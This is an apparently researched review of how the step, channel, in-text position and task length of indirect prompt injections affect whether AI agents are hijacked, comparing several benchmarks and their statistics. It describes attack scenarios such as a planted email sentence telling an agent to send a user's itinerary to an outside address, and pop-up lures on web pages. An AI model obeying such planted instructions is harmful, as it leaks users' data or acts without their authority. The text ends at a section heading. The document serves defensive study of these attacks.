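# How the position, channel and timing of injected text affect whether an AI agent is hijacked

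## How an attacker's text reaches an agent and what counts as a hijack

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses tools to carry out a task. It opens emails, searches the web, edits files and sends messages. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user, some of whom may be hostile. Indirect prompt injection (injection, for short) means instructions that a third party has planted in content an agent reads while working for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated attacks on several systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

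Most research on injections has concerned their wording, but their placement can also matter a good deal. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one instruction placed in both a software project's README, which introduces the project to newcomers, and a data file. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the instruction in both places but followed it only in the README.

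### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare a work trip to Lisbon and send a colleague the plan. The agent reads an email from the host, the user's calendar, a hotel's web page and a file with the employer's travel rules, and then writes the message.

An LLM on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool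 call.

In the Lisbon trip example, the model's input starts as little more than the user's request. The model outputs a call to fetch the email, and the program fetches it and appends it to the input. With the request and the email in its input, the model then outputs a call to fetch the calendar. By the time it writes to the colleague, its input also contains the email, the calendar, the web page and the file, in the order it opened them.

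What a tool returns is a tool result, and all the text that the model has when it chooses its next action is the context. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early design for agents of this kind, wrote the context at step *t* as

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *o* is an observation, such as a tool result, and each *a* is an action. The model picks its next action from a probability distribution π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), so everything it has read and done so far can bear on the choice. The ordered record of a whole run, (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₖ, *a*ₖ) for a run of *k* steps, is its trajectory.

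Text therefore stays in the context after the agent has moved on. Bolin points out that in Codex each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence in the host's email is still there when the agent writes its message four steps later. Very long runs are an exception, because Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length. It also follows that the newest tool result comes last in the context, closest to where the model produces its next action.

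### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose the host's email contains a planted instruction to send the user's itinerary to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and this instruction as tokens (words or pieces of words) in one long sequence.

SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software, and engineers have largely fixed it. An attacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by marking the input as data, so the database never interprets it as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. In his example,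 a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the model that a recruiter uses to score CVs may carry it out. He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with its own privileges that an outsider can trick it into using.

Agents do label their inputs. In Codex, each item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, and they wrap outside text in markers. David C accepts that such measures make a model less likely to obey injected text, but he argues that they do not rule it out because they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not itself make.

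An agent also cannot simply refuse to act on anything it finds in a document. One of the everyday tasks in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is to pay a bill stored as a file, which an agent can only do by acting on the file's contents. The Lisbon agent likewise needs the meeting time from the email and the check-in rules from the web page, so it has to use the text around the planted sentence without acting on the sentence itself.

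The attacker doesn't need access to the agent to deliver the text. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where the text sits on a public page until an agent retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for instance by email.

### What counts as a hijack

The payload is the planted text itself, not the place where it appears. A hijack occurs when the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. Usage varies, and *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection. Separating hijacking from injection is useful because a payload can be in the context without changing what the agent does.

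Whether an agent has been hijacked depends on its actions. The Lisbon agent has been hijacked if it sends the itinerary to the outside address, whatever it tells the user afterwards, but not if it only says it will send the itinerary and never calls the email tool. The main benchmarks apply this rule in slightly different ways. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, look for the harmful tool call in the agent's output. Debenedetti and colleagues inspect the state of a simulated environment after the run to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. They avoided using another LLM as the judge because a payload that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

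Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test for a successful attack in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, their analysis of a public competition where 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. If the agent took the action but disclosed it in that reply, the attack would count as a failure, though it is a hijack by the ordinary definition.

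An agent can also obey part of an attack that is scored as a failure. One goal in AgentDojo was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the attack scored 0%. Other attacks fail because the agent isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested this as a reason. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes an AgentDojo control that gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to see whether it can complete it.

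The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked runs

Papers differ in which runs they count when calculating attack success rate (ASR). Zhan and colleagues mostly report a rate that excludes runs with malformed output. Dziemian and colleagues count every attempt by every contestant, including first drafts, which gives 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or about 3%. Guo and colleagues report a conditional ASR, which counts only runs in which the agent read the payload.

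The number of attempts also affects the success rate. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports an average success rate of 57% across five attack goals when testers tried each attack once, and 80% when they tried each one 25 times. The quality of the attack matters even more. On one set of AgentDojo tasks, the strongest existing attack hijacked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while a new attack that testers had developed against that model succeeded 81% of the time. An ASR therefore depends on the attack and the number of attempts as well as the model, and a comparison between two placements means little unless the model, the wording and the number of attempts stay the same.

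### The two benchmarks of 2024

Many later studies build on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, and the two differ in ways that affect what anyone can learn from them about placement.

InjecAgent combines 17 user requests, each with its own tool, with 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 test cases. Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has already called the right tool, give it a result containing the payload, and watch what it does next. An agent built on GPT-4 with a ReAct-style prompt followed the attacker in 24% of cases, compared with 6.6% for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool use. This design takes little compute and guarantees that the payload reaches the model. But the payload always arrives in the first tool result, so the benchmark can't compare early and late injections. Each tool also has its own request, so a difference in results between two tools could equally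 come from the requests.

AgentDojo runs agents through complete tasks in which they choose which tools to call. It has four simulated settings (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that pair a user task with an attacker's goal. Tasks need up to 18 tool calls, and the agent reads the payload inside realistic content such as the body of an email. The strongest single attack template succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. When the agent reads the payload varies along with the task and the source, and one test case can carry the payload in several places.

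These scores describe models that their makers have since replaced. Guo and colleagues tried three fixed attack templates of the AgentDojo kind on GPT-5.4, and all three scored 0%. But a payload from an attacker model they had trained against GPT-4o worked on GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of the same 30 test contexts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attack success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several of those models also have successors now. Researchers still use the benchmarks, sometimes in extended form. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* puts AgentDojo at over 900 pairings of task and goal, compared with the original 629, and Guo and colleagues made longer tasks by joining six to eight of its tasks together.

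### One sentence in different places

In the Lisbon example, the agent reads the email at step 1, the calendar at step 2, the web page at step 3 and the file at step 4, and writes to its user's colleague at step 5. The planted sentence stays the same throughout, but an experimenter can vary four things about its surroundings.

| Variable | Definition | A change to the trip that aims at this variable |
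|---|---|---|
| Injection step | The step at which the agent first reads the payload | The agent opens the same email third, where before it opened it first |
| Position within the text | Whether the payload stands at the start, middle or end of the document or tool result that contains it | The sentence moves from the top of the hotel page to the bottom |
| Channel | The kind of source that carries the payload | The sentence stands in a web page where before it stood in an email, and the agent opens either one at step 3 |
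| Task length | The number of steps or subtasks that the user's task requires | The user also wants a restaurant and a train ticket |

Some papers call the injection step "depth", and Guo and colleagues call the channel the "surface". Tool descriptions are unusual because they are in the context before the agent calls any tool.

The variables are easy to define but hard to change one at a time. Suppose an experimenter moves the sentence from the email to the web page and the ASR goes up. The move changes the channel, but it also shifts the injection step from 1 to 3 and cuts the distance between the payload and the final message from four steps to two, with only the file now in between. Any of these changes could have raised the rate, so the result doesn't establish that agents trust web pages more than emails.

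Four channels, three positions and four steps make 48 possible placements for injected text. If the agent always reads the channels in the same order, it reads each one at only one step, so only 12 of the 48 placements can occur. Testing all 24 possible reading orders makes the rest possible, and each channel then comes up at each step equally often. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of test on a set of office tasks, using all 24 orders and 1,440 runs. Some tasks don't allow every order, though, because the agent may need information from one channel before it can read another. For example, if it learns a hotel's name from an email, it can't read the hotel's page first.

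When an agent has just fetched a web page, the last line of the page is also the last line of the whole context. An injected sentence there might be effective because it ends the document, or because no other text comes between it and the model's next choice. If the agent fetches the page and a file together, with the file second, the sentence still ends the page but no longer ends the context.

Task length is probably the worst confounder. Extra errands before the email make the injection arrive at a later step. Extra errands after it don't change that step, but they give the agent more actions in which to obey the injected sentence and add text that might weaken its influence. Both lengthen the context, which can also grow without any change in the task, for example if the travel rules run to forty pages instead of one. A longer task may also lead the agent to skip a source, so that the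 attack fails because the agent never read the injected sentence.

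## Reading the injected text and obeying it

An injected instruction can fail at three points. The agent may never open the source that contains it, may read it and carry on with the user's task, or may try to obey it and fail. An attack success rate does not distinguish between these failures. This is a particular problem for research on placement, because moving a payload to another step or source often changes whether the agent reads it.

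### Splitting the success rate

Let *E* be exposure, the event that the agent reads the payload during a run. Let *S* be the event that it starts to carry out the instruction, and *C* the event that it completes the attacker's task. Then

ASR = P(*E*) × P(*S* | *E*) × P(*C* | *S*)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The equation is exact if the agent never starts on the attacker's task without reading the payload, and never completes it without starting. The first condition can fail when the attacker wants something the agent might do anyway, so careful experimenters also run the same tasks with no payload.

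Conditional ASR, the rate over runs with exposure, leaves out the first factor:

conditional ASR = P(*C* | *E*) = P(*S* | *E*) × P(*C* | *S*) = ASR ÷ P(*E*)

Suppose an experimenter runs the Lisbon trip 100 times with the planted sentence on the hotel's web page. The agent opens the page in 80 runs, starts to obey in 40 and sends the itinerary in 30. The three factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, the ASR is 30% and the conditional ASR is 37.5%. The experimenter then moves the sentence to the file of travel rules and runs the trip another 100 times. The agent opens the file in 40 runs and sends the itinerary in 15. The ASR falls to 15% because the agent reads the file half as often as it read the page, while the conditional ASR stays at 37.5%.

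The ASR matters most when deciding whether to deploy this agent, since an unread payload does no harm. Testing whether agents trust files less than web pages requires the conditional rate.

The conditional rate has a weakness too, because the runs with exposure are not a random sample of all runs. If the Lisbon agent checks the travel rules only when a trip looks expensive, the conditional ASR for that file covers only expensive trips, while the rate for the hotel page covers trips of all kinds. A gap between the two rates could then come from the difference in trips rather than the placement. The problem mostly goes away when the agent reads the payload in nearly every run for every placement.

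### Missed exposure in a study of depth

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied how far into a task the payload appeared. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and worked through 20 office scenarios, such as looking up the week's meetings or summarising a financial report. Each scenario had a planned sequence of tools. Rashidi ran every scenario once with the payload in the tool output at each depth from 1 to 5, allowing up to five turns per run. In another 20 runs without a payload, the agent never took the attacker's action.

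The study counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target, for example an email address, appeared in a call to a tool that acts on the world, such as one that sends email or deletes files. This measure can separate exposure to the injected text from obedience to it. But because a single call counted as both starting and completing the attacker's task, it can't separate those two steps.

The ASR was 60% at depth 1, 20% at depth 2, 10% at depth 3 and 0% at depths 4 and 5. The exposure counts suggest that the agent did not become much harder to hijack as the task went on, even though the ASR fell.

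| Depth | Runs with exposure (of 20) | Hijacks | ASR | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 12/18 (67%) |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 4/7 (57%) |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 2/7 (29%) |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0/1 |

If the agent had obeyed two-thirds of the payloads it read at every depth, as it did at depth 1, the ASR would still have dropped to 23% at depths 2 and 3, 13% at depth 4 and 3% at depth 5, given the exposure Rashidi recorded. By this estimate, lower exposure accounts for about 37 of the 40 percentage points lost between depths 1 and 2, and about 37 of the 50 lost between depths 1 and 3.

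The agent missed so many payloads because it often finished before reaching them. In one scenario, the user asks what meetings are on this week. The plan is to look up the calendar, then the contacts, then some notes, but the calendar alone answers the question. The agent was hijacked when the payload was in the calendar result. When the payload was in the contacts, the agent never saw it, because it read the calendar, answered the user and stopped.

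File scenarios went differently, because an agent has to find a report before opening it, and open it before summarising it. Three of the four hijacks at depth 2 came from the four file scenarios, where the attack succeeded three times out of four at depth 2 and two out of four at depth 1. These numbers are tiny, but they illustrate the sampling problem, since the runs that reach depth 2 contain a different mix of tasks from those that reach depth 1.

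The conditional rates in the last column fall at every depth. Rashidi suggests that by the third tool result, the agent has already read two harmless ones, which may give it a settled picture of the task that makes a new instruction look irrelevant. Rashidi labels this a hypothesis and lists rival explanations, including that the scenarios that reach depth 3 differ from the others.

The later cells are too small to establish a trend in obedience. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the four resisted payloads at depth 4, because an agent that still obeyed two-thirds of the time would resist four in a row only about once in 81 tries. But all 20 scenarios have exactly three planned tools, so the agent could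 reach depths 4 and 5 only by making extra calls. Those four runs are therefore unusual, and they are weak evidence of what would happen at the fourth step of a task that needed four or more steps.

The exposure counts are approximate. Rashidi assumed the agent had been exposed to the payload whenever it had made at least as many tool calls as the depth number, and didn't search the agent's context to confirm this. The assumption can be wrong if the agent calls tools out of order, as it did in at least one run. A software bug also kept the payload from ever reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and depth, which a count of tool calls can't detect.

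### Turn limits and a second model

Rashidi also tested whether the limit on turns mattered, using GPT-4o-mini with limits of three, five and seven. In the results table, the ASR at depth 1 was 60%, 60% and 65% respectively, and the rates at depths 2 and 3 did not change. However, a figure summarising the design gives 10% for a limit of three and describes that limit as blocking the attack. The text and the conclusion agree with the table, so the figure is probably wrong.

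The flat result is expected with such short tasks, because raising the cap to seven calls doesn't affect an agent that usually stops after one or two. With the cap at seven, the agent reached the payload in 4 of 20 runs at depth 4, resisting it each time, and in none at depth 5. The experiment therefore can't show whether a higher cap adds risk when the task needs seven calls.

When Rashidi repeated the depth study with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the ASR was 0% at every depth. Haiku called no tool in 9 of the 20 runs at depth 1, but it did the same in 9 of the 20 runs without a payload, so this was how it ordinarily handled these scenarios, not a reaction to the attack. In the four scenarios about deleting data, for instance, it declined the job, said it lacked permission or recommended that the user do it by hand.

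In the other 11 runs at depth 1, Haiku called a tool but did not obey the payload. This is evidence of resistance, though 0 in 11 is still compatible with a true rate of obedience as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval). The deeper positions add very little evidence, because only 18 of Haiku's 120 runs included more than one tool call, so the zeros at depths 2 to 5 mostly come from runs in which it never read the payload.

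Rashidi warns against treating a low ASR as proof of security, and the nine runs without a tool call support this warning. Rashidi also predicts that Haiku's rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a deployment forced it to use its tools. The 11 runs in which Haiku did use them are evidence against this. Forcing tool use would expose Haiku to more injected text, but nothing in the data suggests that Haiku would obey it.

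### Keeping exposure high and checking it

Guo and colleagues dealt with exposure in the design of their experiments. They built three testbeds with ten user tasks each, and all the tasks are long enough to take the agent through several sources:

- The coding tasks each join two to five exercises from Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for agents that work on a command line.
- The tool-use tasks come from AgentDojo and involve email, calendars, web pages, files and bank transactions.
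- The workflow tasks run across GitHub, Slack, Confluence (a team wiki) and Jira (a system for tracking work).

The 30 tasks cover 24 attacker goals and 36 channels. "Channel" is used more narrowly than usual here, so two restaurant or hotel reviews, or two source files, count as separate channels. The researchers kept the payload's wording fixed while they moved it between channels and between the start, middle and end of each one. Scripts then checked the outcome.

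Guo and colleagues designed their tests so that the agent was likely to encounter the payload. In the coding testbed, the user's request begins by telling the agent to look around the project and skim its documentation. They first ran each coding task three times without a payload and kept only the files that the agent opened every time. For tool use, they chose sources that came up in the correct sequence of calls. They also searched the text that the agent retrieved for an exact copy of the payload, which tests exposure more directly than counting tool calls. Their conditional ASRs cover the runs in which they found a copy.

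Exposure still varied widely between agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the project's README and TODO files in under 5% of its coding runs, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. A payload in the README would therefore rarely hijack this agent. Its conditional ASR there is based on very few runs, and Guo and colleagues describe the estimate as unstable.

Timing can also be tested more fairly when agents usually read the injected text. In the read-order experiment on one workflow task, Guo and colleagues found that conditional ASR differed only modestly between agents that read the text early and those that read it late.

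### Ignoring, refusing and trying

An attack can fail in different ways after an agent has read the payload. Guo and colleagues sorted the failures in their tool-use testbed by whether the agent ignored the instruction, explicitly refused or flagged it, or tried to obey it and failed.

| How the attack failed | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the instruction | 81.3% | 66.8% |
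| The agent refused or flagged it | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| The agent tried to obey and failed | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are shares of failed attacks, not of all attacks. Guo and colleagues conclude that injections fail more often because the agent ignores them than because a safety mechanism rejects them. The table is consistent with this, but "ignored" describes only what the agent did and wrote. The scripts can't distinguish a model that recognised an attack without mentioning it from one that never treated the sentence as an instruction. Rashidi raises the same difficulty, and distinguishes a model that rejects an instruction as illegitimate from one that is working on its task and doesn't take up the instruction. The two call for different remedies, because safety training might strengthen the first kind of resistance, while the second could depend on how far the attacker's request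 is from the agent's task.

If an agent silently ignores the instruction instead of openly refusing it, the user isn't warned that something is wrong with the document, and the injected text stays there for the next reader. GPT-5.4 gave an explicit warning or refusal in only about a third of the failed attacks.

The last row allows a rough estimate of the second and third factors. GPT-4o's overall conditional ASR in this testbed was 43.6%, so 56.4% of the payloads it read failed. If both figures come from the same runs, GPT-4o tried and failed to complete the attacker's task in about 10% of the runs in which it read a payload (18.0% of 56.4%). On that assumption, it started to obey about 54% of the payloads it read and completed the task in about 81% of those cases. GPT-5.4's conditional ASR was 0.3%, and none of the failed attacks got it to attempt the task, so almost all of its protection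 in this testbed came from not starting to obey.

### Starting the attacker's task and completing it

GPT-4o's completion rate of around 81% applies to an agent that calls ready-made tools, which may need only a single call to send money or create a calendar event. An agent that works through a web browser has to find the right page, fill in a form and press the right button, and it can go wrong at any of these steps.

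*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and the forum Reddit. It places payloads only where an ordinary user of the site could write, such as in a post or a comment. Each test starts by sending the agent to the page with the payload, so exposure is almost certain. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models to resist injections, *WASP* scores how often the attack diverts the agent at any point and how often the agent completes the injected task.

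The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but no agent completed the attacker's task in more than about 17%. Both maximums come from an agent running on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The attacks diverted it in 72 of 84 tests, and it completed the attacker's task in 14 of those 72, or about one in five. An agent on GPT-4o that worked from annotated screenshots did so in 3 out of 36. Evtimov and colleagues call this failure to finish the attacker's task "security by incompetence".

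To find where the agents got lost, they labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for 21 attacker goals. In nearly half of the attacks, its first action after reading the payload served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and sometimes clicked on unrelated parts of the page even though its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. Most of the goals needed several correct actions in a row. However, the ratio of completed to started attacks is only rough, because a language model judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it had been diverted, while fixed rules checked the final state of the site for completion.

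This kind of protection should weaken as agents get better at using websites, and it also depends on the attack. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a system that generates and revises injections automatically, and compares it with WASP's fixed templates on a set of shared goals, with ten runs for each. The automated attacks succeeded from end to end in 86.7% of runs and the templates in 20%. The comparison favours the new system because its developers chose goals for which they had already confirmed a working attack. An end-to-end rate also doesn't show which of the three factors improved. Even so, the result shows that attacks can be completed more often than they were in WASP.

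*ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a system that restricts what a browser agent may do, also argues that WASP's fixed attacks no longer put a defence under real pressure, because newer models resist them and few are completed. Its case study replaced the agent with a script that carried out the attacker's actions directly. This in effect sets all three factors to 1, so the test measures only whether the defence blocks the action. The system blocked all 12 attacks.

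*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the newest study to separate the two stages, covers more recent models. It tested agents built on eight models across nine simulated websites. Most of its attacks first put something on the page for the agent to click, then present further instructions on the page that the click leads to. The researchers recorded how often the agent clicked and, separately, whether the attacker's change to the site was still in place at the end of the run.

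Averaged over the eight models, agents clicked on malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but pop-up attacks succeeded in only 17.1%. For elements designed to distract the agent, the figures were 47.0% and 17.8%. If every success began with a click, agents that clicked went on to complete the attacker's task a little over a third of the time. GPT-4o clicked on 83.3% of pop-ups, and 42.3% of the pop-up attacks against it succeeded, both above the average.

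Two of the most recent models rarely took the first step. Across all the attacks placed in web pages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 clicked in 1.9% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.1%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o. The click rate includes any runs in which the agent never reached the page with the payload, so it depends on both exposure and starting to obey. Missed exposure is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, though, because six of the eight models clicked in more than 40% of runs on the same nine sites.

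Huang and colleagues also report an average attack success rate of 20.4%. This rate should not be divided by the click rate, because it includes attacks that add text to the user's own request, which are not indirect injections and involve no click. Those attacks succeeded 32.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 32.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol.

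## Injection early or late in a task

Rashidi's agent missed most of the later payloads, so that study does not show whether an agent is less likely to obey a late payload when it does read it. Three other relevant experiments had conflicting results. In one, early injections were more effective. In another, timing had opposite effects on two versions of the same model, and in the third it made little difference. Some of the disagreement may arise because "early" can mean several things.

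### Three meanings of "early"

A payload can be early because the agent reads it at a low step number, because the agent has done only a small share of the task, or because many steps remain before a consequential decision. A consequential decision here is an action with real effects, such as sending a message or paying a bill. Suppose a run has *K* steps, the agent first reads the payload at step *k*, and it takes the decision at step *d*. Then

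step number = *k*

share of the task done = (*k* − 1) ÷ *K*

distance to the decision = *d* − *k*

In the Lisbon trip, the agent reads the hotel's page at step 3 of 5, and the decision comes at step 5, when it messages the colleague. Adding five steps to the trip changes the three measures differently depending on where the steps are added.

| Version of the trip | Step at which the agent reads the page | Share of the task done | Distance to the message |
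|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5 steps | 3 | 40% | 2 |
| Five errands added after the message | 3 | 20% | 2 |
| Five documents added between the page and the message | 3 | 20% | 7 |
| Five emails added before everything else | 8 | 70% | 2 |

Each measure could affect obedience for a different reason. At a low step number, the agent has read little else, so there is less other text to outweigh the payload. When little of the task is done, the agent has more actions left, and so more chances to obey. When the distance is short, the agent has read the payload only recently when it makes the choice the attacker wants to influence.

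The effect of distance should also depend on the attack. An instruction to send the itinerary to an outside address adds an action, which the agent can take at the next step. An instruction to put a false meeting place in the colleague's message can only work when the agent writes that message, so it must still influence the agent at that point.

Moving a payload around one fixed task doesn't separate these explanations, because the share done and the distance change together. In the original trip, moving the payload from step 1 to step 4 raises the share done from 0% to 60% and cuts the distance from four steps to one.

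The share of the task done is the hardest of the three to measure. Nobody knows *K* until the run ends, and a hijack can change it, because the agent may add the attacker's steps or abandon the user's. An experimenter would have to take *K* from a run without a payload. Even then, the same percentage doesn't mean the same stage of work in every task. At 60% of the original trip, the agent has read three sources and written nothing, while at 60% of the version with errands at the end, it has already sent the message and is looking for a restaurant.

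### An advantage for the earliest reachable point

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolHazard* that earlier injections succeeded more often. They used LLMs to build 28 simulated systems, such as a hospital billing system and a railway booking service, with a total of 512 tools and 87 user tasks. The tasks average 15.56 steps, compared with 4.19 for AgentDojo by the paper's count, so early and late injections can be much further apart than in Rashidi's three-tool scenarios.

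Payloads in this benchmark sit in free-text fields that an outsider could plausibly fill in, such as a comment or the body of an email. The researchers first ran each task without a payload, kept only the fields that came up during the run, and ranked them by when they came up. For the timing test, they placed the payload in the earliest field, the second earliest, or one chosen at random, and used the same style of attack throughout. Earlier placement consistently gave a higher attack success rate, but the paper's text doesn't give the size of the effect.

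The test defines injection points by their order within each task, not by step number, so the earliest reachable point might be step 1 in one task and step 6 in another. A randomly chosen point can also be the earliest one. The result therefore shows that, within a task, injections read earlier succeeded more often, but not how quickly the success rate falls from one step to the next.

The test only partly controlled for exposure. The clean runs confirmed that an agent could reach each injection point, but an agent may take a different route on its next attempt, and over 15 steps it has more chances to do so before a late point than before an early one. The researchers also reported the plain ASR, not the conditional one. Missed exposure, which explained most of Rashidi's decline, could therefore explain some of the advantage here, though probably a smaller share, since the researchers had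 already removed points that never came up.

Moving the payload also put it in a different field, which the agent often reads through a different tool. Agents may simply put more trust in the fields they read first, such as the description of the record the user asked about. The test did not vary the reading order, so it could not rule this out.

An early payload also has more time to work. Suppose an agent that has read a payload has a 5% chance of obeying it at each later action. With 14 actions left, the chance that it obeys at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With four actions left, it is about 19%. The early attack succeeds more than twice as often only because the agent has more actions left in which to obey. Real agents may not behave like this. In WASP, nearly half of the attacks on GPT-4o changed its first action after reading the payload. But an experiment that checks only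 the final state of the system, as Mou and colleagues did, can't show whether the agent obeyed at once or ten steps later.

The benchmark's main results come from placements that favour the attacker, because the attack system prioritises points that the agent reads early. With the style of attack used in the timing test, the main ASRs ranged from 31% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to 76% for GPT-4.1. Later placements would presumably have given lower figures.

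### Opposite directions for two Claude models

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that see a computer through screenshots and operate it with a mouse and keyboard. The payloads were visible on the screen, in copies of popular websites. The timing test used an email inbox and a Messenger chat service, with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

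An early injection appeared in the agent's first screenshot, for example as the first email in the inbox. A late one appeared only in later screenshots, for example as the last email. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones, but attack success rates were high for both models in both conditions.

If the reversal is real, early injections are not always stronger, since even two successive models from one company differ. But the test is small. The full benchmark has 13 Messenger cases and 26 email cases for this kind of agent. If the timing test used the same ones, a single Messenger case changes the success rate by nearly 8 percentage points in one pass through the set. Email results also varied widely across three repetitions of the main experiment, with Sonnet 3.7's success rate having a mean of 37.2% and a standard deviation of 12.4 points. This variation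 alone could produce a moderate gap between early and late injections.

Cao and colleagues don't describe checking whether the agent reached the last email. If it sometimes didn't, the hijacking rate for late injections would be lower, which might partly explain why Sonnet 3.7 was safer when the injection came late. It can't explain why Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections, because an agent can't obey an email it hasn't reached. The early payload may also have had an advantage unrelated to timing, because an agent may see an email at the top of an inbox again each time it returns to the list.

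The inbox tasks separate two of the three meanings of "early" better than most tasks do. When the user asks the agent to reply to all the emails, the first and last emails differ greatly in step number and share of the task done, but each comes only a step or two before the agent's next consequential action, a reply. When the user asks for a summary instead, the first email is much further than the last from the point where the agent starts writing. Cao and colleagues used both kinds of task on the email site but don't break down the timing result by task.

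### All 24 reading orders of one task

The read-order experiment that Guo and colleagues ran on GPT-5.4 controls best for the source. They took one office task with four sources (a GitHub review comment, a Slack message, a Confluence page and a Jira ticket) and rewrote the user's request 24 times, each time asking for the sources in a different order. For each order, they placed the injection in each of the four sources, with five attacker goals and three positions within the text, for a total of 1,440 runs. Each source appeared equally often at each place in the order, so a more persuasive source couldn't make one place look more dangerous than another.

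| When the agent read the payload | Conditional ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First of the four sources | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Last | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

These conditional rates aren't distorted by cases where the agent never saw the injection. They don't fall steadily with reading order, since the second source has the lowest rate. Guo and colleagues note that the intervals overlap and conclude that success depends less on reading order than on the source and the injection's position within it.

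There are too few data to show that order has no effect. An interval gives the range of true rates that fit the results reasonably well, so two sources with overlapping intervals can still have very different true rates. For example, the true rates could be 8% for the first source and 4% for the last, which would make an early payload twice as effective as a late one. They could also be 5% for the first and 7.5% for the last, which would make the late payload more effective.

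The width of the intervals implies that each rate is based on roughly 300 payloads read and 10 to 20 hijacks. From those counts, a rough 95% interval for the first-source rate divided by the last-source rate is 0.7 to 2.7. A fivefold effect is therefore very unlikely, but a twofold one is still possible. Reliably detecting a drop from 6% to 3% would take around 750 payloads read at each place in the order. These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat the runs as independent when all of them share one task and five attacker goals.

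There were so few hijacks mainly because GPT-5.4 is resistant to injection. Its conditional ASR across the workflow testbed was 3.8%, and most of its failures involved a single goal, spreading a phishing notice. A less resistant model would have produced more hijacks from the same number of runs, which would have made the comparison clearer.

The design also does not separate the three meanings of "early". Within one task of roughly constant length, a payload in the first source has a low step number, comes when little of the task is done, and is far from the summaries the agent writes at the end. If agents obey more readily both when a payload comes early and when it is recent at the moment of decision, the two effects would oppose each other, and position could appear to make no difference.

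These results are compatible with early injection working better in ToolHazard, where agents may have read early payloads more often and had more actions left to obey them.

### Distance to a consequential decision

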